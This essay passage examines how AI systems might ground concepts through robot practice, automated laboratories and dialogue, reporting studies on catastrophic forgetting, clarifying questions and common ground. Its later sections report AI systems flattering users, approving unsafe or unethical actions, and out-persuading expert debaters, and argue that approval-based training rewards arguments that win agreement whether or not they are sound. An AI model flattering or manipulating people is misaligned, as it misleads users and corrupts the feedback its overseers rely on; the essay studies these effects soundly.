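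Recap more than doubled the number of espressos made and difficult garments folded per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before practice. Success exceeded 90 per cent on every task except folding varied laundry, where the test garment was a button-up shirt. In a narrower test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time under a strict standard that required the collar to face up.

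How the model learned from the attempts mattered as much as having them. Amin and colleagues used the same data with two established learning methods, and neither produced a model much better than the one that had not practised. Outcomes alone don't show which of thousands of movements caused a failure, so Recap uses a second network to help locate it. That network can identify the moment when the sleeve snagged, but it doesn't identify mistaken ideas about cloth.

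Another system judges its own progress during practice. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its success rate on four real-world tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts.

### Do abstract concepts need a body?

All these gains are in control. One reason to expect more from a body is that people may understand abstractions through physical experience, as the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). In their account, we say prices "rise" because a pile grows taller as we add to it, and we "defend" a position in an argument much as we would a place.

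In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that thinking of a concept partly re-enacts the perceptions, movements and feelings that went with it. Even the concept of truth could work this way. When someone tells you there is a cup on the table, you imagine it, then look and see that it matches what you imagined. On this account, your concept of truth draws on many experiences of finding such a match.

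The strong version of the theory holds that re-enactment is part of understanding, so a mind that couldn't re-enact anything wouldn't have the concept. In one of the best-known experiments in its favour, from 2002, people judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, as when they pulled the hand back for a sentence about someone giving them something. The effect even appeared for abstract transfers, such as being told a story. But when 18 laboratories repeated a version of the experiment under a plan fixed in advance, none found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero (Morey and colleagues, 2022).

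Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested the theory differently in 2016, by studying people born without functional arms or hands. These people recognised, anticipated and remembered others' hand movements as well as anyone else, although they could never have made those movements themselves. Brain scans often show activity in motor areas when people read action words. But Bradford Mahon and Caramazza pointed out in 2008 that this activity could follow from understanding a word without being part of it, just as a dog's mouth waters after it recognises the dinner bell.

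This evidence counts only against the strong version. People born without hands have still pushed, fallen and felt hungry, so the findings don't show what a mind without any body could understand. AI-written proofs are better evidence of that, at least for mathematics. A weaker version, that bodily experience shapes what concepts contain, fits the finding that language models describe "grief" with fewer feelings than people do. The weaker version predicts differences in what comes to mind, but doesn't imply that a model without a body must reason badly.

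### Does robot training improve reasoning?

If bodily experience helped a model reason, a vision-language-action model should score higher on general questions after robot training than before. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used questions about pictures to compare several robot models with the models they were built from.

| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA, built from it | Gemma 3 12B | VLM2VLA, built from it |
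|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-level subjects | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| Questions that require the picture | 38.8 | 0 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| Science diagrams | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Text in photographs | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Charts | 16.7 | 0 | 55.1 | 58.3 |

OpenVLA, an ordinary robot model, lost nearly all its ability to answer test questions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Guessing would earn about a quarter of the marks on the multiple-choice tests, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving usable answers. Its knowledge might be gone or just inaccessible. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) found a similar collapse when it trained Qwen3-VL only on robot movements. The model's score on a test of which objects are in a picture fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent.

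Hancock and colleagues attribute the damage to the form of the data. Robot recordings differ greatly from the text a model has learned from, and many developers represent movements with tokens the model rarely uses, so training has to change the model a great deal. VLM2VLA instead represents movements in words, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. The resulting model kept over 85 per cent of the original model's performance.

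Hancock and colleagues separated these two changes by training a second version on the same data, with the same small set of weights, but with rare tokens in place of the digits in each movement. It kept its general knowledge about equally well, so the small set of weights seems to account for most of the protection. But a robot model can evidently keep knowledge that its movements don't draw on, and the wording mattered once the robot had to use that knowledge. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, the version that used words succeeded in 60 per cent of 30 trials, and the version that used rare tokens in 30 per cent.

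Describing movements in words has drawbacks. VLM2VLA typically took 6.1 seconds to produce each set of movements and couldn't rotate its gripper, while the robot that Amin and colleagues trained received 50 commands a second. OpenVLA was also still the best model at simple pick-up tasks like those it had trained on.

Other teams protect the original model in different ways:

- Some mix ordinary questions about pictures into the robot training. This failed in *TwinBrainVLA*'s test, even with equal amounts of each kind of data, but *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) reports that its own mixed training preserved general visual understanding while improving spatial and robot tasks.
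- *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) stops corrections to the module that produces movements from altering the rest of the model. Its robots followed instructions in ordinary language better as a result.
- *Bring Back Language to Actions* combines the numbers inside a finished robot model with those of the original, without further training.

Most of these methods limit how far robot experience can change the model. That preserves what the model knows about friction, but may also preserve its errors. *Bring Back Language to Actions* notes the same trade-off in the most cautious approach, which freezes the original model entirely and so prevents it from adapting its representations to physical control.

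Some embodied training improves reasoning, though the tests closely resemble the training. *EmboMatrix* (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters by letting it act in simulated environments, and the model outperformed a strong baseline by 14.2 per cent at making decisions in such environments. In *Robot-R1* (2025), a model learned to predict a robot's next position by writing out its reasoning and receiving rewards for correct predictions. It reasoned better about controlling robots than models trained to copy the right answers. Neither result concerns fairness or supply, or even friction as a general idea.

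A body isn't always necessary for reasoning about physical tasks either. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that before any training on robot movements, Gemini 2.0 could locate objects and control a robot by writing code for it.

The controlled comparisons don't support the idea that robot training improves abstract reasoning. The best methods preserve most of what the model knew. VLM2VLA scored higher than the original model on three of the twelve general tests and lower on nine, which looks more like a small loss with some noise than a gain from robot training. The comparisons can't rule out a benefit from much richer experience. VLM2VLA learned from recordings of people controlling a robot arm, so, like the kitten in the basket, it didn't control the movements it learned from.

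### A laboratory that changes the next proposal

An AI system can act on the world without a humanlike body, and the results may be direct evidence for or against an abstract hypothesis. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model's task was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses bacterial extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of living cells.

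GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested four times each on plates with 384 tiny wells. A program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how brightly each well glowed, which showed how much protein it contained. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next round. The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes over six rounds in six months. OpenAI puts the total at more than 36,000 with further tests included.

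The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

GPT-5 designed the first round without any experimental results. In the second, it used data from the first to find cheaper recipes with similar yields. It also identified certain energy-carrying molecules as a large part of the cost and suggested cheaper substitutes. The researchers bought those they could find, and several ended up in the best recipes. The experiments also ruled out some ideas. One phosphate compound brought no benefit, and attempts to replace two ingredients with simpler relatives failed.

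It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from this feedback. After the third round, people improved the bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA design. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the earlier record. Costs then fell sharply, but any of these changes could have contributed. Smith and colleagues didn't run a parallel series in which GPT-5 proposed recipes without seeing the results.

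GPT-5's explanations need a separate check. In the last round, recipes containing the chemical spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine, and may have added it to those that were promising for other reasons. Testing otherwise identical recipes with and without spermidine would show how much it helps. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

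Even a real experiment can be an imperfect proxy for the one that matters. The recipe that was cheapest in 2-millilitre tubes produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe produced 2.77 in the tubes and 0.78 in the wells. Anyone choosing between them by yield in the wells would have picked the more expensive one. Smith and colleagues also tried one of their recipes on twelve other proteins and could detect nine, so a recipe tuned for one protein doesn't work for all of them.

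### Slow trials and unreliable sensors

Physical feedback is slow to collect. To test whether a change has raised a robot's success rate at making espresso from 90 to 95 per cent, engineers would need about 430 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At up to 200 seconds an attempt, that could take a day of continuous work per version, excluding clean-up. By comparison, a physics engine can simulate a hundred short collisions in under a second.

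Robots that learn from their own attempts also need a lot of human help. In Amin and colleagues' experiments, people judged the robot's attempts, corrected some of them and reset the scene. The robot explored little and mostly repeated, with small random variations, what already seemed to work. A robot that learns this way is more likely to refine a familiar method than to discover a better one.

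The Ginkgo laboratory ran thousands of trials at once, but most reactions needed about 20 hours, and GPT-5 had only five chances to revise its ideas after seeing results. Running more trials in parallel would make each result more precise but wouldn't give GPT-5 more chances to revise.

Sensors also make mistakes, and small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a robot's grasps succeed 80 per cent of the time, and its success detector is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the grasp succeeded or failed. Of every 100 grasps, the detector reports 74 as successes, including 2 that failed, and 26 as failures, including 8 that succeeded. Nearly a third of the robot's retries will therefore be of grasps that had worked. If the robot moves on only when the detector reports success, about 2.7 per cent of the steps it accepts will have failed, and about 24 per cent of ten-step plans will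 contain at least one failed step.

Repeating a measurement reduces random errors but not errors that all the repeats share. In the first round at Ginkgo, supposedly identical wells often differed by more than 40 per cent, a problem recorded in GPT-5's notes. Staff changed some of the solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. If every well had received too little of one ingredient, the four copies would have agreed and the error would have been harder to notice.

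A sensor may also miss the relevant property. Amin and colleagues' robot had three cameras and received the positions of its joints and grippers, but had no sense of touch. It could detect a cup slipping by its visible movement, but couldn't detect the grip weakening beforehand. If two surfaces look alike and differ only in friction, such a robot can tell them apart only by trying them.

Some abstractions refer to things that no sensor measures. A robot can count the tins on a shop's shelves, which is part of what "supply" means, but not the tins that a manufacturer would make if the price doubled. It can use scales to learn to cut a cake into two equal slices, correcting itself whenever one is heavier, but the scales don't measure whether equal slices are fair when one child baked the cake and the other has had no lunch.

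## What can dialogue with people anchor?

To help children share a cake fairly, a system would have to learn which reasons people accept for a bigger slice, such as having baked the cake or missed lunch.

Promises depend on people even more directly. "I'll be there at six" can be a promise, a guess or a threat, and a microphone may record much the same sounds each time. When the words are a promise, they create an obligation because people customarily hold one another to promises. What counts as rude also depends on custom, since keeping your shoes on indoors is rude in some homes and normal in others. A system could learn from many camera recordings of hosts frowning, but its evidence would then be the hosts' reactions.

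People can also tell a system what they have seen and what they meant. A cook can tell a robot which drawer holds the knives, though the robot could check by opening it. Someone who asks for "the blue coat" knows which coat they mean, and the robot can't learn that by searching the wardrobe.

### How people establish that they understand each other

Common ground is what the people in a conversation know, believe or assume together, and know that they share. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 how people build it. A speaker presents something to a listener, and the contribution is complete only when both have enough evidence that the listener has understood.

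What a listener does next is often better evidence of understanding than what they say. Suppose Ana asks Ben to put out the small plates. Ben asks, "The white ones?", which is a request for clarification. Ana says yes, and Ben acknowledges this with "Okay" and comes back with white saucers. "No, I meant the ones for cake," says Ana, which is a repair, and Ben fetches the cake plates. His "Okay" suggested that he understood, but his choice of saucers showed that he and Ana had agreed only on the colour.

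How much evidence of understanding speakers need depends on the purpose of their conversation. A pilot reads an altitude back to the control tower, while two people chatting in a queue can let a misheard word go.

Building common ground takes effort at first but saves it later. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person repeatedly described abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order. The speaker first described one figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round called it just "the ice skater". Someone who joined in that round might not have known which figure the speaker meant.

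### Agents that agree on words

The AI researcher Luc Steels studied how machines could reach such agreements without starting from a human language. In his naming games, software agents invent words and keep the ones that work. The best-known version, the Talking Heads experiment of 1999, gave the agents cameras pointed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. A game went roughly like this:

1. Two agents look at the same shapes from slightly different positions. One is the speaker and the other the hearer.
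2. The speaker picks a shape and finds something that sets it apart from the others, such as being furthest to the left.
3. It says the word that has worked best for that property so far. If it has no word, it makes one up, such as "wabaku".
4. The hearer looks for a shape that fits its own meaning for "wabaku" and points to it.
5. If the hearer is right, both agents raise the word's score and lower the scores of competing words. If it is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the shape, and the hearer stores a guess about what "wabaku" means.

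Over hundreds of thousands of games, the agents invented about 8,000 words, but Steels reported that a core of about 100 covered basic concepts such as left, red and large. A word that worked slightly more often gained a higher score, so agents used it more, and competing words died out.

Two agents can succeed at a game while meaning different things by the same word. If the leftmost shape is also the only red one, the speaker can mean "left" and the hearer can understand "red", and the hearer will still point to the correct shape. They discover the mismatch only when a red shape appears on the right. In the same way, people might not notice that a model confuses friction with stickiness.

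Talking can also change the concepts themselves. In 2005, Steels and Tony Belpaeme simulated agents that learned to divide up colours. The agents' colour categories became alike when success in the naming game also adjusted those categories, but remained more varied when each agent learned alone.

### How often language models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model does what Ben did. The researchers took 300 conversations between people, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, GPT-3.5 wrote its own next message from the conversation so far. The researchers then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

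On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human messages to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28 per cent of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11 per cent. People asked for clarification in 3 per cent, and GPT-3.5 never did. In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asked whether this meant a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead remarked that leading a class was a big responsibility.

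Training on people's preferences seems to be part of the cause. The researchers trained an open model first on example conversations, which had no clear effect, and then on preferred answers. The longer this second stage lasted, the less the model's timing in checking understanding matched people's. In the preference data, 18 per cent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14 per cent of the preferred ones. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more didn't solve the problem, because it then asked follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its messages, far more often than people did, and still often at different points from people.

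Two years later, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users clarified something in 6 per cent of their turns, and the models in 2 per cent. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. But users had to correct the chatbots more often. About 18 per cent of users' turns with chatbots were repairs, compared with 3 per cent with the human assistants, although the tasks were not identical. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants.

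Misunderstandings tended to follow one another. In one set of logs, a user's first message after the opening request had a 12 per cent chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding. If it was, the next message had a 30 per cent chance of being one too. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but hard requests would produce repeated failures even if it didn't.

Shaikh and colleagues used the same logs to build a test of whether models ask questions when they should. Models from 2024 and early 2025 responded correctly to 96 per cent of requests that needed no question, but to only 2 per cent of those that needed one. The second figure depends on debatable labels, which a separate network assigned by forecasting how users would react. One request labelled as needing a question asked for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, so a model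 that just offered a prediction would fail.

Models may recognise an ambiguity and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as who played Annie, a part that different actresses took in different films. Most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when told to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5 per cent of cases. The gap is probably a little smaller than it looks, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous.

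### Describing baskets to a partner

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by text chat. One partner described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to pick them out from 16 and arrange them in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets.

In a task that involved describing baskets, pairs of people improved from 80 per cent correct to over 90 per cent while using fewer words. One pair, for example, came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Pairs of GPT-5.2 models started at 92 per cent and fell to 77 per cent. They began with about three times as many words as people and did not use fewer in later rounds. People did worst when GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions. Accuracy started at about 85 per cent and fell by an average of 15 points a round, partly because the model sometimes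 described the baskets in the wrong order and kept adding details to descriptions that had already worked.

GPT-5.2 has successors, and the researchers turned its reasoning off so that it would reply quickly. They also ran a few pairs with reasoning on.

| GPT-5.2's reasoning, both partners | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (18 pairs) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
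| Low (one or two runs) | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium (one or two runs) | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High (one or two runs) | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

With reasoning on, most of the decline disappears. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground here either, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. The length of the conversations is better evidence for their view, since these pairs, too, kept using long descriptions when a short name would have done.

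Training models to do more of this checking may help, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that people work better with models adapted this way. An assistant that works with someone for months also has to remember what they agreed on. It may store a short summary of each conversation, and *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether such summaries preserve common ground. For example, if a summary records that Ana likes white plates but omits the agreement that "the small plates" means the ones for cake, the assistant may not know which plates she means.

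### When a question is worth asking

Checking everything would be tiresome, so an assistant has to weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a mistake. Suppose a user asks it to delete "the old report", and two files fit. The likelier file is the right one 60 per cent of the time. If deleting the wrong file counts as a loss of 10 and asking counts as a loss of 1, always picking the likelier file gives an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Asking is therefore better, provided the user's answer settles which file to delete.

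More generally, if the likelier reading has probability *p*, a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, asking pays when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

With these penalties, the assistant should guess only if it is more than 90 per cent sure, and otherwise ask. If the penalty for a mistake were 1,000, the threshold would rise to 99.9 per cent.

Users don't always give clear answers. If the user's reply identifies the right file only 70 per cent of the time, asking and then acting on the reply has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, the same as guessing. If replies are less reliable than that, guessing is better.

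The calculation also relies on the assistant's own estimate of *p*. If it is 95 per cent sure of a reading that is right only 60 per cent of the time, it expects an average loss of 0.5 from guessing and doesn't ask, although the true average is 4. Training can also distort how the assistant weighs asking against guessing wrong. Someone comparing two single answers sees that a question is a nuisance but doesn't see the repairs a wrong guess would need later, which may be why questions were more common among the rejected answers.

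*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave a model 1 point for identifying what the user meant and subtracted points for the text it wrote and for unhelpful questions.

| Model | Identified the meaning | Questioning turns per request | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 |
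| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |

K2-V2 generated almost no questions and was usually wrong. K2-Think V2 averaged about four questions per request but was still less accurate than GPT-4.1, and its score is low mainly because its output was so long. GPT-4.1 averaged about one question per request here but generated few in Su and Cardie's test, so the number of questions depends heavily on the set-up.

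Asking questions was less useful when users were vague, as the calculation predicts. Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 2.0 questioning turns with vague users instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71 to 67 per cent. But another language model played all the users in this test, and real people may lose patience sooner.

### Teaching a robot by talking to it

A robot that follows instructions has to connect words with the objects in front of it, and people rarely use the same words. In an example from *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025), three people watched the same video of a simulated robot cooking a slice of potato, then wrote instructions for it. One located the counter by a blue plate, another by a soap container and the third by a loaf of bread.

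A language model can translate much of the informal instructions people give into simple commands. ChatGPT, for example, turned one person's "make right around corner of counter" into an instruction to walk forward and then turn right. But general knowledge isn't enough for a robot to work out which drawer holds the knives in a particular kitchen, or how the owner likes eggs. The robot can find the knives by looking, but it has to ask about the eggs. Lindes and Skiker propose a robot that remembers such answers, so that people have to explain "the knife drawer" only once.

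Earlier robots learned parts of this. One from 2002 learned words such as "red" and "ball" by linking speech to what its camera recorded. Another, from 2018, could find "the red cup on the left" and ask a question when several objects matched the description. Lindes and Skiker have not fully built their system and plan to test it in simulation, so their design is not yet evidence that the approach works.

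In the prototype described in *Situational Grounding within Multimodal Simulations* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2019), people taught an animated character a concept with several parts, a staircase, by guiding it as it built one from six simulated blocks. Both could see the same table, and the person could correct a misunderstanding when the character moved the wrong block. Speech alone often isn't enough for this. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2020) point out in *Neurosymbolic AI for Situated Language Understanding* that the voice assistants of the time couldn't answer "What am I pointing at?" because they couldn't see the speaker's hand.

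The sessions produced 17 staircases for the system to learn from. All of them satisfied the people who built them, but some had gaps between the blocks, and others had crooked or turned blocks. Some of this variety came from people struggling with the controls. If someone accepts a staircase with a gap, that doesn't show whether gaps are allowed or the person just stopped trying to fix it. A follow-up question such as "Would it be better without the gap?" could settle that.

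A robot can use a camera to check what it is told about red cups and staircases. If it learned "fair" or "rude" through instruction, it would have to rely much more on what its teacher said, and would find it harder to tell if the teacher was mistaken or eccentric.

### Why agreement is not truth

Common ground requires a shared belief, but the belief need not be true. A person can understand a model perfectly, agree with it and still be wrong. If a model outputs that bats are blind and its users also believe it, conversation will confirm the mistake.

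How serious this is depends on the concept. If Ana and Ben both understood "I'll be there at six" as a promise, that shared understanding is much of what makes it one. A household's agreement largely settles what is rude in that household. Fairness is harder, because a whole town can agree on an unfair arrangement. People who call it unfair give reasons, such as the missed lunch, that sometimes change others' minds, so they aren't just misreporting local custom. So a system learning about fairness needs people's objections and the facts behind them as well as their verdicts.

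Agreement is worth even less if the system helped to produce it. A model can do this through flattery, by repeating people's views back to them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. If a user says that the baker should get the whole cake and the model agrees, the model learns nothing new about fairness from the user's satisfaction.

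Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured flattery in about 10,000 conversations. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. Some of them then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, which were about as flattering on average.

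Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The chatbot still raised points that users had missed, and users may have made some allowance for its bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, the chats produced less convergence but didn't drive people further apart than having no chat.

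Whether people want flattery is less clear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies in which people trusted flattering models more and rated their answers more highly. But participants in a study by Conlon and Schwardmann found an extra-flattering version of a model less useful than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like.

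### Manufactured agreement

A model can also persuade people to adopt its own view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

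The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. Messages with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the claims didn't have to be true. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

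The effect also appeared in a separate experiment on donations, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These systems were instructed to persuade, and a model seeking feedback would not be. But a model that argues for its view before asking people whether they agree has the same persuasive abilities. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. If the system counted the people who changed their minds as confirmation of its view, it would be measuring its own influence.

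Agreement is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to accept the claim when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being right. If someone accepts 80 per cent of correct claims and 20 per cent of wrong ones, their agreement raises the chance to 80 per cent. If a persuasive model gets the same person to accept 90 per cent of correct claims and 80 per cent of wrong ones, their agreement raises the chance only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

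Training a model on people's approval rewards it for exploiting this. Training may find arguments that win approval whether or not they are sound, just as the search found grips that a simulator wrongly rated as good.

### Getting answers the model hasn't shaped

The simplest safeguard is for the system to ask people what they think before it gives its own view. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure the chatbot's influence only because they had recorded people's leanings first. The wording also matters, since "How should they divide the cake?" is less leading than "Is it fair to divide it equally?" But first thoughts can be poor, and people may change their minds for good reasons. If the system asks again after the discussion, it can record what changed and which argument changed it.

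The system can also ask people again later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system that recorded opinions only at the end of the chat would have greatly overestimated its lasting effect on people's opinions, though lasting agreement isn't proof either.

People with direct experience of a fact are harder to talk out of it. Someone who has watched a water thermometer fail in a fridge has a reason to reject an elegant argument that it works. General expertise is not the same as direct experience. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, most of whom knew the subject, to predict the result of their experiment before seeing it. Of these, 82 per cent expected AI advice to push people further apart, but it brought them closer together.

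Asking several people also helps but, like voting over a model's own answers, it removes only the errors they don't share. If five people repeat what they read in the same newspaper, their majority answer is no more reliable than the answer of any one of them. A popular chatbot can have the same effect, because users who have discussed a question with the same model are not independent sources, even if there are a million of them. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found may make their answers more alike even where it makes them more accurate.

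Asking a range of people about a practice also shows where it varies. If half the households on a street want shoes off at the door and half don't mind, the average of their answers describes none of them. A visiting robot would do better to learn that homes differ and ask at each one.

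## How can simulation, action and dialogue be combined and tested?

Whether people take their shoes off at the door can be a matter of custom alone, but many useful claims depend on both custom and physics. An AI system that has read about lorries and falling objects might conclude that stacking heavier boxes lower makes any load safer. Because the claim covers every load, one load that is less safe with its heavier boxes lower would refute it. To look for one, people must first decide what "safer" means. The warehouse example below is invented, but its physics is standard.

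### One claim, three kinds of test

Suppose the system takes "safer" to mean "harder to tip over" and begins with a physics engine. If a stack's centre of mass is at height *h* and its base extends a distance *b* to each side, the stack tips when the floor tilts by more than

*θ* = arctan(*b*/*h*),

provided nothing slides first. Take three 40-centimetre cubes that weigh 20, 10 and 5 kilograms. With the heaviest at the bottom, the centre of mass is 43 centimetres up and the stack tips at 25 degrees. With the heaviest on top, it is 77 centimetres up and the stack tips at 14.5 degrees.

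That supports the claim. Because simulations take little compute, the system can also try thousands of unusual loads. One pairs a 20-centimetre toolbox weighing 12 kilograms with a 60-centimetre box of bedding weighing 8 kilograms. With the toolbox underneath, the bedding overhangs it on every side and tips off at 18 degrees, whereas the stack stands until 29 degrees with the bedding underneath. The claim is therefore false as stated, and the system narrows it to boxes of the same size.

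A robot then stacks real boxes on a tilting platform. Some have a slippery plastic wrapping and slide at 14 degrees in either stacking order. The engine would have shown this with the right friction value, but an engine that treats boxes as rigid can't show a damp carton buckling. When the heaviest of the three boxes is at the bottom, it carries 15 kilograms and may give way if its cardboard is damp. A light plastic crate at the bottom might easily have held the other two boxes, which together weigh 30 kilograms. The claim must therefore also be limited to boxes of the same strength.

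Neither test would reveal that tipping isn't the only danger. Warehouse workers might point out that lifting the 20-kilogram box off the floor is harder on the back than lifting it from waist height. They might add that bleach should go below food, however little it weighs, in case it leaks. They probably couldn't say at what angle a stack tips, but they know what "safer" has to cover. Asking them first would have saved work, because their answer determines what the engine and the robot should measure.

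### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the system ends up with a more modest claim, that stacking heavier boxes lower reduces injuries in this warehouse when the boxes are alike in size and strength. It starts with even odds that this is true. The simulation gives a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The robot's result is eight times as likely, and the workers' answers are twice as likely. If the three sources are independent, the odds multiply:

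1 × 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 to 1, or about 98 per cent.

The sources often aren't independent. Suppose the person who answered was a safety engineer who relied on a textbook that treats boxes as rigid, as the simulator does. Given the simulation's result, we would expect the engineer to agree whether or not the claim is true, so the factor for the engineer's answer falls from 2 to 1 and the odds fall to 24 to 1. If the robot used only new, dry boxes, which are nearly rigid, its factor might fall too, perhaps from 8 to 2, which would bring the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Each source's factor should be how many times more likely its result is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given the results already in hand*, just as the accuracy assigned to each step of a long argument should assume that the earlier steps were right.

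A flaw shared by all the tests also limits how strongly they can support a claim, however many are run. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that all the tests share a flaw that makes them support it anyway. Supportive results are then at least 5 per cent likely if the claim is false and at most 100 per cent likely if it is true, so they can't favour it by more than 20 to 1. Another thousand simulations with rigid boxes won't raise that limit, but one trial with damp cartons might.

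*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds simulations automatically from a robot's own map of a room. One language model predicts what the robot can do with each object, and another evaluates the robot's plan from a text record of what changed in the simulation. This feedback improved plan success by about 39 per cent on average. But if the map labels a crate of glasses as tins, the planner, the simulator and the evaluator could all use the wrong label and agree with one another.

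### When the sources disagree

The most useful information in a disagreement is where it came from, and taking a vote or an average would discard it. Some disagreements are only apparent. If the engine ranks the bottom as the best place for the heavy box and the workers want it at waist height, both may be right, because a low box is less likely to tip the stack and a waist-high one is easier on the workers' backs. The warehouse then has to weigh one risk against the other, or buy a lifting table.

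Resolving a real conflict between sources requires a test for which the possible explanations predict different results. Suppose the engine predicts that a stack will stand until the platform tilts to 25 degrees, but the robot's stack falls at 15. The cardboard may have sagged, or the platform's tilt sensor may be wrong. Repeating the trial with wooden blocks of the same size, weight and friction would help distinguish between these explanations. If the blocks stand until 25 degrees, the cardboard probably sagged. If they also seem to fall at 15, a sensor error is more likely. Until someone runs this test, the system can restrict its advice to loads on which the sources agree.

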